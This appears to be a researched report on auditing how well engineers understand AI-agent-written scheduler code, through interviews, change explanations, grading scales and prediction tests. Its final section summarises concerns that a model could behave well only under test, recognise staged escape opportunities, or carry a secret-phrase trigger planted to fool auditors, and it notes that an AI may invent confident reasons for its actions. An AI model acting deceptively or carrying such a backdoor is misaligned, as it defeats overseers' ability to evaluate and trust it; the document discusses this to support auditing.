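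STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, which gave it a practical reason to avoid interviews. Half an hour of questions for each would take 600 to 800 hours, not counting the time to read the papers. It could instead interview authors only when it is about to accept their papers. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes a lighter requirement for papers produced mainly by AI. Their authors would declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. This declaration is written evidence, a signed statement by the authors about their own understanding.

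### Fluency and nerves

Scorers can easily mistake fluency for understanding, or nerves for a lack of it. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, describes the halo effect, in which an examiner's view of one quality influences their judgement of others. First impressions can also outweigh what comes later. An engineer who often presents to customers may therefore score well on a module she has never opened.

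In the study by Sarne and colleagues, students who typed more got higher scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44. This does not prove a bias toward longer answers, because people who know more may have more to say. Talking for longer did not help in the New York exams. The shortest exam in the first term lasted nine minutes and got the highest score, 19 out of 20, while the longest lasted 41 minutes and got 12.

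Nerves are common as well. In the New York surveys, 83% of respondents in the first term and 63% in the second found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. One student wrote that the difficulty was sometimes in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Scoring is also a problem. According to *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, examiners can pick out excellent candidates more easily than they can tell poor ones from average ones. An audit most needs the second distinction.

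To limit the effect of delivery, such as an accent or a shaking voice, one of the two scorers can work from a transcript without the engineer's name. If that scorer regularly gives quiet engineers higher scores than the other does, delivery is probably affecting the results. Both scorers should check each answer claim by claim, since a polished sentence may contain no claim.

Scorers can also practise on answers written by the auditor, including fluent answers that are wrong and halting ones that are right. Challen and Zilles tested their AI with simulated students, including one who confidently made things up. They had to invent a scientific procedure for these tests because an AI playing an ignorant student kept revealing what it knew about real subjects. An auditor who uses AI to write the practice answers can base them on an invented module for the same reason.

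Nervous engineers should get a practice interview about a module outside the sample, see each question in writing, and have time to think. The New York examiner at first interrupted after five seconds of silence to ask whether the student was still there. Students still complained when the limit was raised to 15 seconds, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30.

An engineer who has a bad day should be able to ask for a second interview, with new questions. In the study by Sarne and colleagues, students who retook an exam typically gained 11 points. But most of them retook it because of a low score, and low scores tend to rise the second time by chance alone. If the auditor re-interviews only the engineers who did badly and keeps only their new scores, the team will look better than it is, so the auditor should report both scores.

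## Asking people to explain a change

In an explain-the-change challenge, the auditor asks an engineer to explain one recent change she approved, whereas the structured interviews cover whole modules. By approving the change, she accepted responsibility for letting it run on the cluster, so it is fair to question her about it. A change is much smaller than a module, so the auditor might prepare an answer key in a few hours instead of two days. The challenge also tests whether she is keeping up with the agents' changes.

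### Running the challenge

The company's records list every merged change (one that has gone into the code the cluster runs) and who approved it. The auditor draws from this list at random, as with the modules, but leaves out changes that only rename or reformat things. In the invented case, the auditor draws two changes per engineer, one from the past week and one from two to three months ago, for a total of 24.

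For each change, the auditor compares the code before and after, runs both versions in the test copy and writes the answer key. The engineer learns which change it is only when the session starts, and then has ten minutes to reread the code without AI tools. The auditor asks how she decided to approve the change, then what it does, why the agent did it this way, what the alternatives were, what it could break and how to undo it. Finally, the auditor asks about a small variation on the change.

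Suppose one sampled change affects how the scheduler makes room for urgent jobs. The scheduler used to interrupt the job with the lowest priority. Now it interrupts whichever low-priority job saved its progress most recently. The company had asked the agent to reduce how much work jobs lose when storage is too slow for a new save.

| Question | Answer key |
|---|---|
| What does the change do? | It interrupts the low-priority job with the most recent save. Jobs that have never saved come last. |
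| Why this way? | The aim was to lose less work. Nobody recorded a reason for comparing save times rather than the work at risk. |
| What else was possible? | Multiply each job's machines by the time since its last save, and interrupt the job with the lowest result. Or wait longer for a new save, which delays the urgent job. |
| What could it break? | It can interrupt a huge job instead of a tiny one. Jobs that save often also get interrupted again and again. |
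| How would you undo it? | The old code cannot read the new job records, so somebody must convert them before restoring it. |
| Variation: no job may be interrupted more than twice a day. What would have to change? | The scheduler has to count each job's interruptions, and it needs a rule for when every candidate has reached the limit. |

Huge jobs are in serious danger. Suppose an urgent job needs eight machines while storage is slow. The scheduler can interrupt either a job on 1,000 machines that saved ten minutes ago or a job on ten machines that saved an hour ago. It interrupts the larger job and destroys 10,000 machine-minutes of work, when interrupting the smaller one would have destroyed only 600.

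The auditor invents the variation, so the engineer cannot have read the answer anywhere. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* includes a similar proposal, that students modify their own homework in real time during an oral exam. The AI examiner that Sarne and colleagues built can propose a change to a student's code and ask how the code's behaviour would differ. The variation should be small, because a large one would test general design skill more than knowledge of this change.

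Some questions will be too easy. Before each exam, course staff removed unsuitable topics, including those that students could have answered from the assignment instructions alone. They removed about 15% of the generated topics in all. The auditor can give the questions to a competent outsider who has read only the agent's description of the change, and drop any that the outsider gets right.

### Say, Do, Understand

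The auditor can borrow a grading scale from *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026). Its "Say, Do, Understand" method separates evidence of what developers write to an AI agent, what they do while it works, and what they can explain afterwards.

They tried the method in March 2026 on ten experienced developers who used AI coding assistants daily. The developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to an application for tracking golf competitions, which had about 67,000 lines of code and which none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks with 136 automated tests, and had to pass every test for one task before starting the next. After finishing each task, or running out of time on it, they explained how they had worked with Copilot and how their solution worked.

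The researchers used one scale for the explanation of the process and another for the explanation of the solution. Three AI models from different companies graded every answer separately, and the majority decided. The models compared the explanation of the solution with the code that the developer had committed (saved to the project as finished work). When the models' agreement fell below 0.80, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the researchers clarified the scale and had the models grade everything again. Agreement ended at 0.88 for the process and 0.81 for the solution. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers adjusted the scales on the same answers. They also measure agreement among AI models, and human graders might have given different scores.

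To compare understanding with test results, the researchers added up each developer's understanding scores for the first two tasks, for a maximum of 14, and split the group in half on each measure. Eight of the ten developers were in the same half on both measures. One of the other two passed all 112 tests for the first four tasks but scored 0 for understanding, and told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests, too few to have finished the second task, but scored 10 for understanding.

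The first of these cases is much more striking than the second. A company that had looked only at tests would have ranked the developer with no understanding above the average of the four who did well on both measures. In the second case, the developer's understanding score of 10 was just above the dividing line of 9.5, and only a little better than the 8.5 average of the four developers in the lower half on both measures.

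Activity records would not have helped the company much either. The four developers who did well on both measures spent an average of 1.5% of their time looking at code, and the one who passed 31 tests spent 0.7%. The four in the lower half on both measures spent the most time on it, at 7.7%, though one person accounted for most of that. Those who explained their work well spent more time watching the agent. With ten people, these differences could easily be chance, but they are a reason not to treat a log of opened files as evidence of understanding.

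### The two scales on the scheduler change

The process scale runs from 0 to 3. In the study, it covered how the developer had worked with the agent, but for the audit it can cover how the engineer came to approve the change.

| Score | Account of the process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions nothing that the person did | "It's been fine since it went in." |
| 1 | Lists actions without reasons | "The agent wrote it, I looked it over and approved it." |
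| 2 | Connects at least one action to a reason, but leaves gaps | "Users were losing work, so I had the agent change which job gets interrupted." |
| 3 | Gives a connected account from the first approach to the outcome, with reasons | "Users were losing work. The agent first wanted to wait longer for saves, but that held up urgent jobs. So we went by the last save. I replayed a week of jobs, less work was lost, and I approved it." |

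The solution scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Score | Account of the solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not explain how it works | "It makes interruptions smarter." |
| 1 | Gets the central mechanism wrong | "It works out which job would lose the least work and interrupts that one." |
| 2 | Contains an important error, leaves out the central mechanism or covers only side details | "It adds the time of the last save to each job's record." |
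| 3 | Explains the central mechanism correctly, but narrowly or without much detail | "It interrupts whichever low-priority job saved most recently." |
| 4 | Explains several mechanisms specifically and covers much of the change | "It interrupts the low-priority job that saved most recently. The time comes from a new field in the job record, which storage fills in after each save. Jobs that never saved go last." |

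The answer that scores 1 describes exactly what the company asked the agent to build. A grader who compared it with a general account of the feature would probably give it full marks. The grader has to read the code to see that the scheduler compares save times and ignores the number of machines, and that the engineer is therefore wrong about what she approved.

The researchers added the two scores together, though they acknowledge that the scales measure different things. An auditor should keep the scores separate. An engineer who scores 3 for the process and 1 for the solution reviewed the change with some care and still misunderstood it, so the company may need smaller changes or better review tools. An engineer who scores 1 for the process and 4 for the solution may have approved the change carelessly and learned how it works later. The auditor can also check an engineer's account of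 her review against the records. If the engineer says she read the change closely but approved 600 lines 40 seconds after the agent submitted them, her account is false.

Neither scale covers answers about alternatives, breakage, undoing the change or the variation, so the auditor can mark those on the five-point scale from the interviews. Under the agreed standard, the auditor uses the variation only for changes to the 40 critical modules.

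### Counting what an explanation contains

Another way to grade an explanation is to count what is in it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues asked 16 people to complete two spreadsheet tasks with AI agents. One agent paused after each step, explained it and let the user correct it. The other made all its changes at once and then summarised them. After each task, the researchers asked participants to "explain what the agent did and why".

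Raters counted how often each explanation mentioned a step or result, the reason for a change, a formula or piece of logic, a mistake by the agent, or a specific column, cell or value. Explanations averaged 4.38 such mentions with the agent that paused and 2.94 with the other (p = 0.015). Participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either agent, so the difference would not have been visible in the finished work, as in the Copilot study.

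Counting the specific details in an explanation is easy because it needs no answer key, but the count doesn't check whether those details are right. An engineer who confidently named three wrong fields in the job record would get three points. An auditor could use the count to notice vague answers, but not to conclude that someone understands the change.

### Old changes and borrowed summaries

The developers in the Copilot study explained their work immediately after doing it, so the study did not test what they would have remembered later. An engineer being audited may have approved a change ten weeks ago and dozens more since. If she cannot explain it, she may have forgotten it or never understood it.

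Asking each engineer about one recent and one older change helps show whether engineers forgot the changes or never understood them. If the team does well on last week's changes and badly on the older ones, forgetting is the more likely cause. If it does badly on both, many engineers probably approved changes without understanding them. The comparison works for the 12 engineers as a group, but one pair of changes is too few to judge one engineer, because the older change may have been harder. Agents may also have rewritten the code since, so the auditor should show the engineer the version she approved.

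The time allowed for rereading must be too short for a newcomer to work out the change from scratch. White and colleagues, in their experiment on reading code with AI, kept the code visible during the quiz but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions, to discourage students from leaving the reading until the quiz. The auditor can give a few outsiders the same changes and the same time limit, and shorten the limit if they do as well as the engineers.

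The engineer could also explain the change by repeating what the agent wrote about it. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods (2026)* describes a course in which the instructor removes all comments from students' code before they defend it aloud. AI-generated code comes with fluent comments, so "understanding can be performed by reading the narration aloud". An auditor should likewise remove the agent's comments and its description of the change before asking for an explanation.

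The instructor concedes that a student can paste the stripped code into an agent the night before and rehearse good answers about its purpose. He replies that a student who practises until they can answer probing questions well has built the understanding that the course wants. This is a good argument for a course, which is meant to teach, but it works less well for an audit. An engineer who studies two changes overnight still doesn't understand the hundreds that the auditor did not pick, so she should not know in advance which changes she will have to explain.

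The agent's description can still help the auditor choose questions. Suppose it says that restoring the old code is enough to undo the change, but the auditor has found that the old code cannot read the new job records. The auditor can ask an engineer how to undo the change. An engineer who repeats the description's answer has probably not checked whether it is correct.

### Fewer reviewers ask for explanations

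Colleagues used to ask many of these questions during ordinary code review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. When checking complicated logic, 70.9% said they ask the author of a human-written change for clarification, but for an AI-written change only 50.0% said they ask the person who prompted the AI.

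The reviewers were more careful with AI-written changes in some ways. 65.0% run or inspect tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones, and the share who rewrite some of the logic themselves is 20.5%, compared with 11.1%. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block it if it were AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it were human-written. They may ask less because they doubt that anyone has the answer. One respondent wrote that "with AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 29.7% mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether a human understood the change.

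These are reviewers' own reports, and the survey asked about "the author" in one case and "the human prompter" in the other, which may account for some of the drop. Still, if an engineer's colleagues stop asking her why a change works the way it does, she loses a reason to find out, they don't learn it from her, and the auditor may be the first person to ask.

In the survey, 55.2% of respondents said their own reasoning through the critical cases most often convinces them to approve AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. So the auditor can also ask the engineer which critical cases she considered before approving, then check whether they include the one where storage is slow.

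### Comprehension gates

Some teams require an explanation of a change before they merge it, which practitioners call a comprehension gate. Tavantzis and colleagues collected practices that include a rule never to release code the developer cannot explain. They also describe a coding agent set up to quiz the developer about the code it generated and block the change until they can explain it. Developers can also impose a gate on themselves. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects (2026)* quotes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

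A gate can quiz developers on every change, while an auditor can test only a few. It also comes before the change can do any harm. But an agent that marks answers about its own code may accept a wrong answer that repeats its own mistake. One practitioner warned that an AI asked why it did something may invent "a confident-sounding reason". A developer with a deadline also has a strong incentive to rush the quiz, perhaps with help from a second AI.

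A record that an engineer passed the gate is therefore paper evidence. An auditor can test the gate by drawing some of the 24 changes from those that went through it. If engineers often cannot explain last week's changes even though they passed a quiz on them, the gate isn't working.

University courses have gone further than most companies in making people explain work they have handed in. Ipeirotis and Rizakos started their AI-run exams because students who had submitted thoughtful project analyses could not discuss them, and the pattern was "too consistent to be nerves". In the course that Sarne and colleagues examined, students could use AI assistants, and doing so was not meant to affect their grade. One student's code had strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern repeated across four files, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Another could not explain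 a command that ends a loop in their own program, said the loop would keep running, and scored 69.

An auditor should likewise not penalise an engineer because an agent wrote the change. People also struggled to explain their own code before generative AI. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of introductory programming students whose code had passed the tests struggled to explain it.

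### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide what to require of people who submit AI-written changes. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 AI policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Contributors must be closely involved under 67.3% of the policies, for example by understanding, reviewing, explaining or testing the change, so the share that specifically require an explanation is probably lower. The human contributor is accountable under 43.4%. The researchers found no AI policy for most of the 2,000 popular projects.

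Several large projects have rules that resemble the challenge:

| Project | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system | Contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers, who decide what gets in, may ask for a more detailed explanation to make sure they do. |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Contributors must read AI-generated code before asking for a review, and should be able to answer questions about it. |
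| Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome | Authors must understand their changes. Those who submit changes they don't understand risk losing their right to approve code. |
| rust-analyzer, a code-analysis tool for the Rust language | Contributors must be able to explain changes in their own words, including when they answer questions. |

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also tell contributors not to submit a change they cannot defend, and let maintainers reject such changes without a detailed review. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own change descriptions. In discussions on Chromium, "a human reply must get a human reply", so an agent may not answer a reviewer's questions. rust-analyzer's *AI Policy* lets maintainers hide comments they believe an AI wrote.

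The main Rust repository has one of the more demanding rules. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) announced in August that five Rust teams had adopted a policy for the repository. According to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, contributors must arrange AI-written code with a reviewer beforehand, and both must understand it. The Rust Project also suggests that reviewers ask authors to explain a change in their own words and identify relevant edge cases, which is close to what an auditor would ask.

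Not every project wants contributors to explain their changes. Hora and colleagues quote one policy that tells contributors they "do not need to fully understand every line" that an agent generated. They studied what the policies require, not how often maintainers ask for explanations or how well contributors answer. Most of these explanations are given in writing, where a contributor can pass off an AI's answer as their own. That may be one reason 27.8% of the policies ban AI from comments and discussions.

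These rules are also easier to enforce on strangers than on colleagues. A kernel maintainer who rejects an unexplained change loses little, because the contributor did the work. If the scheduler company rejects its own engineer's change, it delays a feature it wanted, so its managers will be tempted to accept a weak explanation.

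## Asking people to predict what the system will do

In a prediction test, an engineer says what the scheduler will do in a given situation, and the auditor checks the prediction by running that situation in the test copy. The auditor only has to describe the situation clearly and observe what happens, whereas judging an explanation of a module requires understanding the module first.

Prediction tests can therefore include modules that the auditor has no time to reconstruct. The 42 deep reviews take 84 working days. If each case takes the auditor 20 minutes to write and run, testing the 12 engineers on 20 cases each takes 80 hours, or ten working days. Those cases can come from any of the other 358 modules.

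The run shows what the scheduler does, which may differ from what it should do. If an engineer predicts that the scheduler will destroy a week of training and it does, the prediction is correct. The test copy may also behave differently from the real cluster, for example because its storage is faster. The auditor can check for this by replaying some real jobs from the logs and comparing the outcomes.

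### Writing the cases

The auditor mixes four kinds of case. These are examples for the module that interrupts jobs:

| Kind of case | What the engineer reads | What happens in the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | An urgent job needs eight machines. Three low-priority jobs hold eight each, and last saved five, 20 and 50 minutes ago. Which one stops? | The one that saved five minutes ago |
| Boundary | An urgent job needs 200 machines. None are free, and low-priority jobs hold 199. How many of those jobs stop? | All of them, and the urgent job still cannot start |
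| Failure | The scheduler crashes and restarts while it is waiting for a job to save. Who has the machines five minutes later? | The low-priority job, because the scheduler has forgotten the interruption |
| Altered component | Storage stops recording when each job saved. Which low-priority job stops first? | The one with the lowest job number, because every job now looks as if it has never saved |

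The auditor can take ordinary cases from the logs and boundary cases from limits in the settings files. For the other two kinds, the auditor breaks or changes something in the copy. An auditor who doesn't know a module may write ten cases that all run the same few lines of it. The auditor can check for this with a coverage tool, which lists the lines of code that each case runs.

The auditor can also draw cases from the agent's description of a module, because people tend to fill its gaps with guesses. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's decisions on credit card limits. Participants usually interpreted the explanations correctly, but when they needed information that was missing, they often made up a plausible assumption without noticing. If the agent's description says that the scheduler "saves progress before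 releasing machines", an engineer may assume that it waits for the save to finish. The auditor can look for statements like this and write a case about whatever they leave out.

### Forward simulation

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions have long used a similar test, called forward simulation. According to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) justify the test by arguing that we can say we understand the rules we have inferred for a model if we can use them to predict its output correctly.

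Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful studies, with 32 undergraduates. One model judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Few of the explanations clearly helped. The most striking result for an auditor is that participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes before they saw any explanations, when guessing would have given about 50%.

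Hase and Bansal followed four rules to keep people from succeeding without understanding, and each has a counterpart in an audit:

- The test cases were different from the ones participants had studied. The auditor should likewise avoid cases that appear in the scheduler's documents or automated tests.
- They compared each result with a baseline from people who had seen the same examples without explanations. In an audit, the outsider baseline does this job.
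- The model was wrong in half of the cases, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score only 50%.
- Participants had to answer every question, so nobody could do well by answering only the easy ones.

The rule about including the model's mistakes may be the easiest to forget. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with language models, which is much cheaper. In one version of the test, the language model saw only the task and the names of the possible answers, and nothing about the model it was supposed to predict. It still predicted more than 70% of that model's outputs correctly on several datasets. Since half of the outputs were mistakes, it must have matched at least 40% of the mistakes. The language models seem mostly to have solved the task and given their own answer.

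An engineer who knows a lot about schedulers in general could do well on the test by predicting what a sensible scheduler would do. About half of the cases should therefore have results that a sensible design would not produce, such as interrupting 199 machines' worth of jobs with no benefit. The auditor can find these cases by privately running a larger batch and choosing from the results. A colleague who hasn't seen the results then gives the test and, once the engineer has committed to her predictions, runs the cases again in front of her.

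People may also predict better in a test than they would at work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks that used a simulated AI to judge how much fat was in a meal. Participants predicted the AI's decision in one task and made the decision themselves with its help in the other. They preferred and trusted explanations based on examples when predicting, but explanations based on rules when deciding. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, which they may not do when they are busy with other work. An engineer who correctly predicts the result of a crash during a save may never have thought about crashes when she approved the code, so her prediction is evidence of what she can work out, but not of how carefully she reviews.

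### Recording confidence

The engineer should give a percentage with each prediction to show how sure she is, because a confident mistake is more dangerous than an unsure one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives some reason to expect confident mistakes. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers were overconfident, and adding plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

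The auditor can combine confidence and correctness in a Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two engineers each predict four cases and get three right. The first is 90% sure every time. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is 0.84 / 4 = 0.21. The second is also 90% sure of the three right answers, but only 50% sure of the wrong one, which adds (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so her score is 0.28 / 4 = 0.07. The second engineer has a better idea of which part of the scheduler she doesn't understand.

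Someone who says they are 50% sure of every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the answers are right or wrong, so a higher score means the stated confidence was worse than useless. The auditor should always report the number of right answers too, because an engineer who got every answer wrong and said she was 0% sure of each would get a perfect Brier score of 0.

Some cases give different results from run to run because the result depends on which of two messages arrives first. The auditor can run such a case 50 times and ask people to predict how often a given result will occur. People don't seem to notice randomness very well. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), a study of 200 people, found that making a text classifier more random made people's predictions of its output less accurate, but they did not feel that it had become less predictable. An engineer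 who predicts a single definite result for a case that varies may not know that either message can arrive first.

### How many questions, and what counts as a pass

A short test can fail people who understand the system and pass people who don't. Suppose an engineer has the same chance p of getting each of n questions right, and each answer is independent of the others. Her chance of getting at least k right is the sum, for every i from k to n, of:

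C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The table gives the results for three people who get 80%, 60% and 40% of such questions right in the long run.

| Questions | Pass mark | 80% person passes | 60% person passes | 40% person passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 13 | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 13% | 0.2% |
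| 40 | 29 | 91% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

A test with 20 questions and a pass mark of 13 separates someone who predicts correctly 80% of the time from someone who does so 40% of the time very well. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, the 80% person fails about one time in eight. Someone who predicts correctly 60% of the time passes either test about 40% of the time, so neither test is very informative about them.

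The test has to exclude people who score no better than outsiders, so its length and pass mark depend on the outsider baseline. If outsiders get about 40% of the questions right, the 20-question test with a pass mark of 13 works well. If they get 60% right, 42% of them would pass. A pass mark of 15 would exclude most of these outsiders, but also one in five people who understand the scheduler. To keep both error rates below 10%, the auditor would need about 40 questions and a pass mark of 29.

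The auditor could recruit five outsiders from another company and give them the same help and time limit as the scheduler's engineers. Their 100 answers would be enough to estimate a 40% baseline to within about ten percentage points. The auditor should use this baseline to set the pass mark before grading the engineers' answers. Some outsiders should also get the agent's description of each module, as in the explain-the-change challenge.

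In a study of 1,150 participants, Colin and colleagues divided the prediction accuracy of people who had seen explanations by that of people who had not. In one experiment, the model told huskies from wolves mainly by the background of the picture. By the end, people who had trained with the best explanation method correctly predicted 84% of its decisions, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations. In another experiment, the model classified everyday photographs and got half of them wrong, and no explanation method improved people's predictions overall. A baseline matters in an audit too, because an engineer's score of 80% is a much better result if outsiders score 40% than if they score 75%.

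The calculation assumes independent answers, which is too optimistic if several questions concern the same module. An engineer who doesn't understand the module will probably get most of them wrong, so the auditor learns less from 20 questions about four modules than from 20 questions about 20 modules. Yes-or-no questions are also too easy to guess, since someone who flips a coin gets 13 or more out of 20 right about 13% of the time. It is better to ask which job stops or how many machines come free.

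Testing a whole team also makes it more likely that someone fails by bad luck. If 12 engineers who each predict 80% of cases correctly take the 20-question test with a pass mark of 13, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them fails. The auditor can retest anyone who fails, using new cases. Someone who predicts 80% correctly would fail both tests about one time in a thousand. The retest would also raise the chance of passing for someone who predicts 40% correctly, from 2% to about 4%.

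### A gap that questions about changes missed

The experiment by Balepur and colleagues gives reason to be careful with one kind of prediction question. Students built a web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot, and nobody told them that they would later have to answer questions about their code or extend it.

The table gives the average scores on the four types of question. The first two types tested recall, and the last two showed students a piece of their own code.

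| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would be right 50% of the time, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. An auditor who had asked only about changes would have concluded that the two groups understood their code equally well.

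Balepur and colleagues suggest that the change questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still learn how their website behaves without learning the code. The second explanation is plausible, because the students could watch the game run while they worked on it. If it is right, the agent users did understand part of the system, and the change questions measured that part correctly.

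The change questions may also have tested general knowledge of websites. One showed the student the code that finds the game's status line by its name, and asked what would happen if the name changed in one place but not the other. The status line would never update, which any competent web developer could work out from the code on the screen. Giving the same questions to outsiders would have shown whether this was the problem. Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code, and they got only 38% right, but there is no such check for the change questions.

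Each student also answered at most three change questions, so the results are uncertain, and the chatbot users could have been up to about 18 percentage points better on these questions. That would still be smaller than the 23-point gap on purpose questions.

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured player symbols and a reset button to their games, and everyone used the chatbot. Agent users scored about four points higher on average, a difference well within chance. A statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out, with the agent users' better starting code adding about 18 points and their poorer understanding of it taking away about 20. The model cannot prove that poorer understanding lowered the scores. Even so, an auditor who tested only whether people could modify their code might have missed the gap in understanding here too.

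How students worked with the agent may also have affected their scores. The seven who sometimes accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, and the six who sometimes let edits through without reviewing them averaged 62%. But the more careful students also already knew more about web development.

For the scheduler, the auditor should make questions about altered components harder to answer from general knowledge. The engineer should not see the altered code, and the effect should show up outside the altered component. In the example of the missing save times, the alteration is in storage, but the result depends on how another module treats a job with no save time, which an outsider could not know. Even these questions could miss what the agent users lacked, so an auditor also needs other kinds of test.

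### Right predictions without the mechanism

People can often predict what a system will do from experience alone. An engineer who has watched the scheduler's logs for a year may know that large jobs tend to lose their machines in the evening, but not why. She will predict ordinary cases well until an agent changes the rule that produced the pattern.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction and explanation in the same participants. The researchers told 200 people that an AI was sorting wavy lines into two classes, but there was no AI. They had built each line with either a peak or a valley hidden at a random place among similar bumps. A highlighted region showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without it, and then described the pattern they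 thought the AI was using.

In the group whose highlights were always accurate, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. Someone guessing would do that about six times in a thousand, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. But only 12 of them described the real rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern.

Some of the 11 may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. A bump in a wavy line is hard to describe, and an engineer would probably find it easier to say why a job stopped. Others may have learned to associate a certain look with a certain answer. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but auditors are most concerned with cases that don't.

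The auditor can make it harder to predict correctly from patterns alone by writing pairs of cases that look alike but have different outcomes. In the first case, a job on 1,000 machines last saved its progress ten minutes ago, a job on ten machines last saved an hour ago, and the scheduler stops the large job. The second case swaps the save times, and the scheduler stops the small job. An engineer who has noticed only that large jobs usually get interrupted will get the first case right and the second wrong. The auditor can give credit only for getting both right.

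A wrong prediction doesn't prove that someone misunderstands the system. An engineer who understands every module involved can still lose track of a case with six jobs and two failures, so the auditor should keep each case small enough to work through in about three minutes and let the engineer use paper.

### Predicting what a trained model will do

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed testing how well developers understand their models, in addition to testing how the models behave. He worried that a model might deceive its testers by behaving well only during tests. Detecting this from behavior alone requires outwitting a capable model, so he wanted developers to show that they know what kind of model they have trained and why training produced it. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable.

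Hubinger did not know how developers could demonstrate that they understand a model, and called this a critical open problem. He considered asking them to predict how the model would behave in new situations, but had two objections. First, developers who predict well in situations an auditor can test may still predict badly in the ones that matter most, such as when the model has a real chance to escape human control. An auditor can't safely create that situation, and a deceptive model might recognise an imitation. Second, developers could predict well without understanding the model, for example by training a similar one and watching what it does.

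The strictest version of such a test would ask developers to predict the probability the model gives each likely next word after hundreds of prompts they have never seen. They would not be allowed to run the model, or to use any AI whose own outputs they could not predict in the same way. Probably nobody could pass this test for a large model today. Someone who passed would presumably know a great deal about the model, but might have learned mostly what text usually looks like.

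Developers could also cheat by training the model to respond in a simple way unless a prompt contains a secret phrase. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would see only predictable behaviour. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. To make this harder, the auditor could take prompts from real use of the model, though rare behaviour could still go unnoticed.

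The ban on AI helpers matters because prediction can be automated. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes training a separate model to forecast an AI's behaviour from a single record of its reasoning, as an alternative to explaining the AI. For example, the model might forecast how often the AI would give the same answer if asked again. Such forecasts could be very useful for deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer. But a developer who used the forecaster to pass a prediction test would have shown only that the forecaster works.

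Developers can also predict the result of training a model before they train it. *Position* (2026) argues that AI researchers describe in great detail how models behave after training but rarely say beforehand what they expect. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests how well people and AI models predict such results. Each question presents a dataset and several recipes for training a small model on it, and the test-taker chooses the recipe that will give the best result. The datasets are artificial, so nobody can answer by remembering published results. The test measures general intuition about training, so an auditor would also need questions about the organisation's own models.

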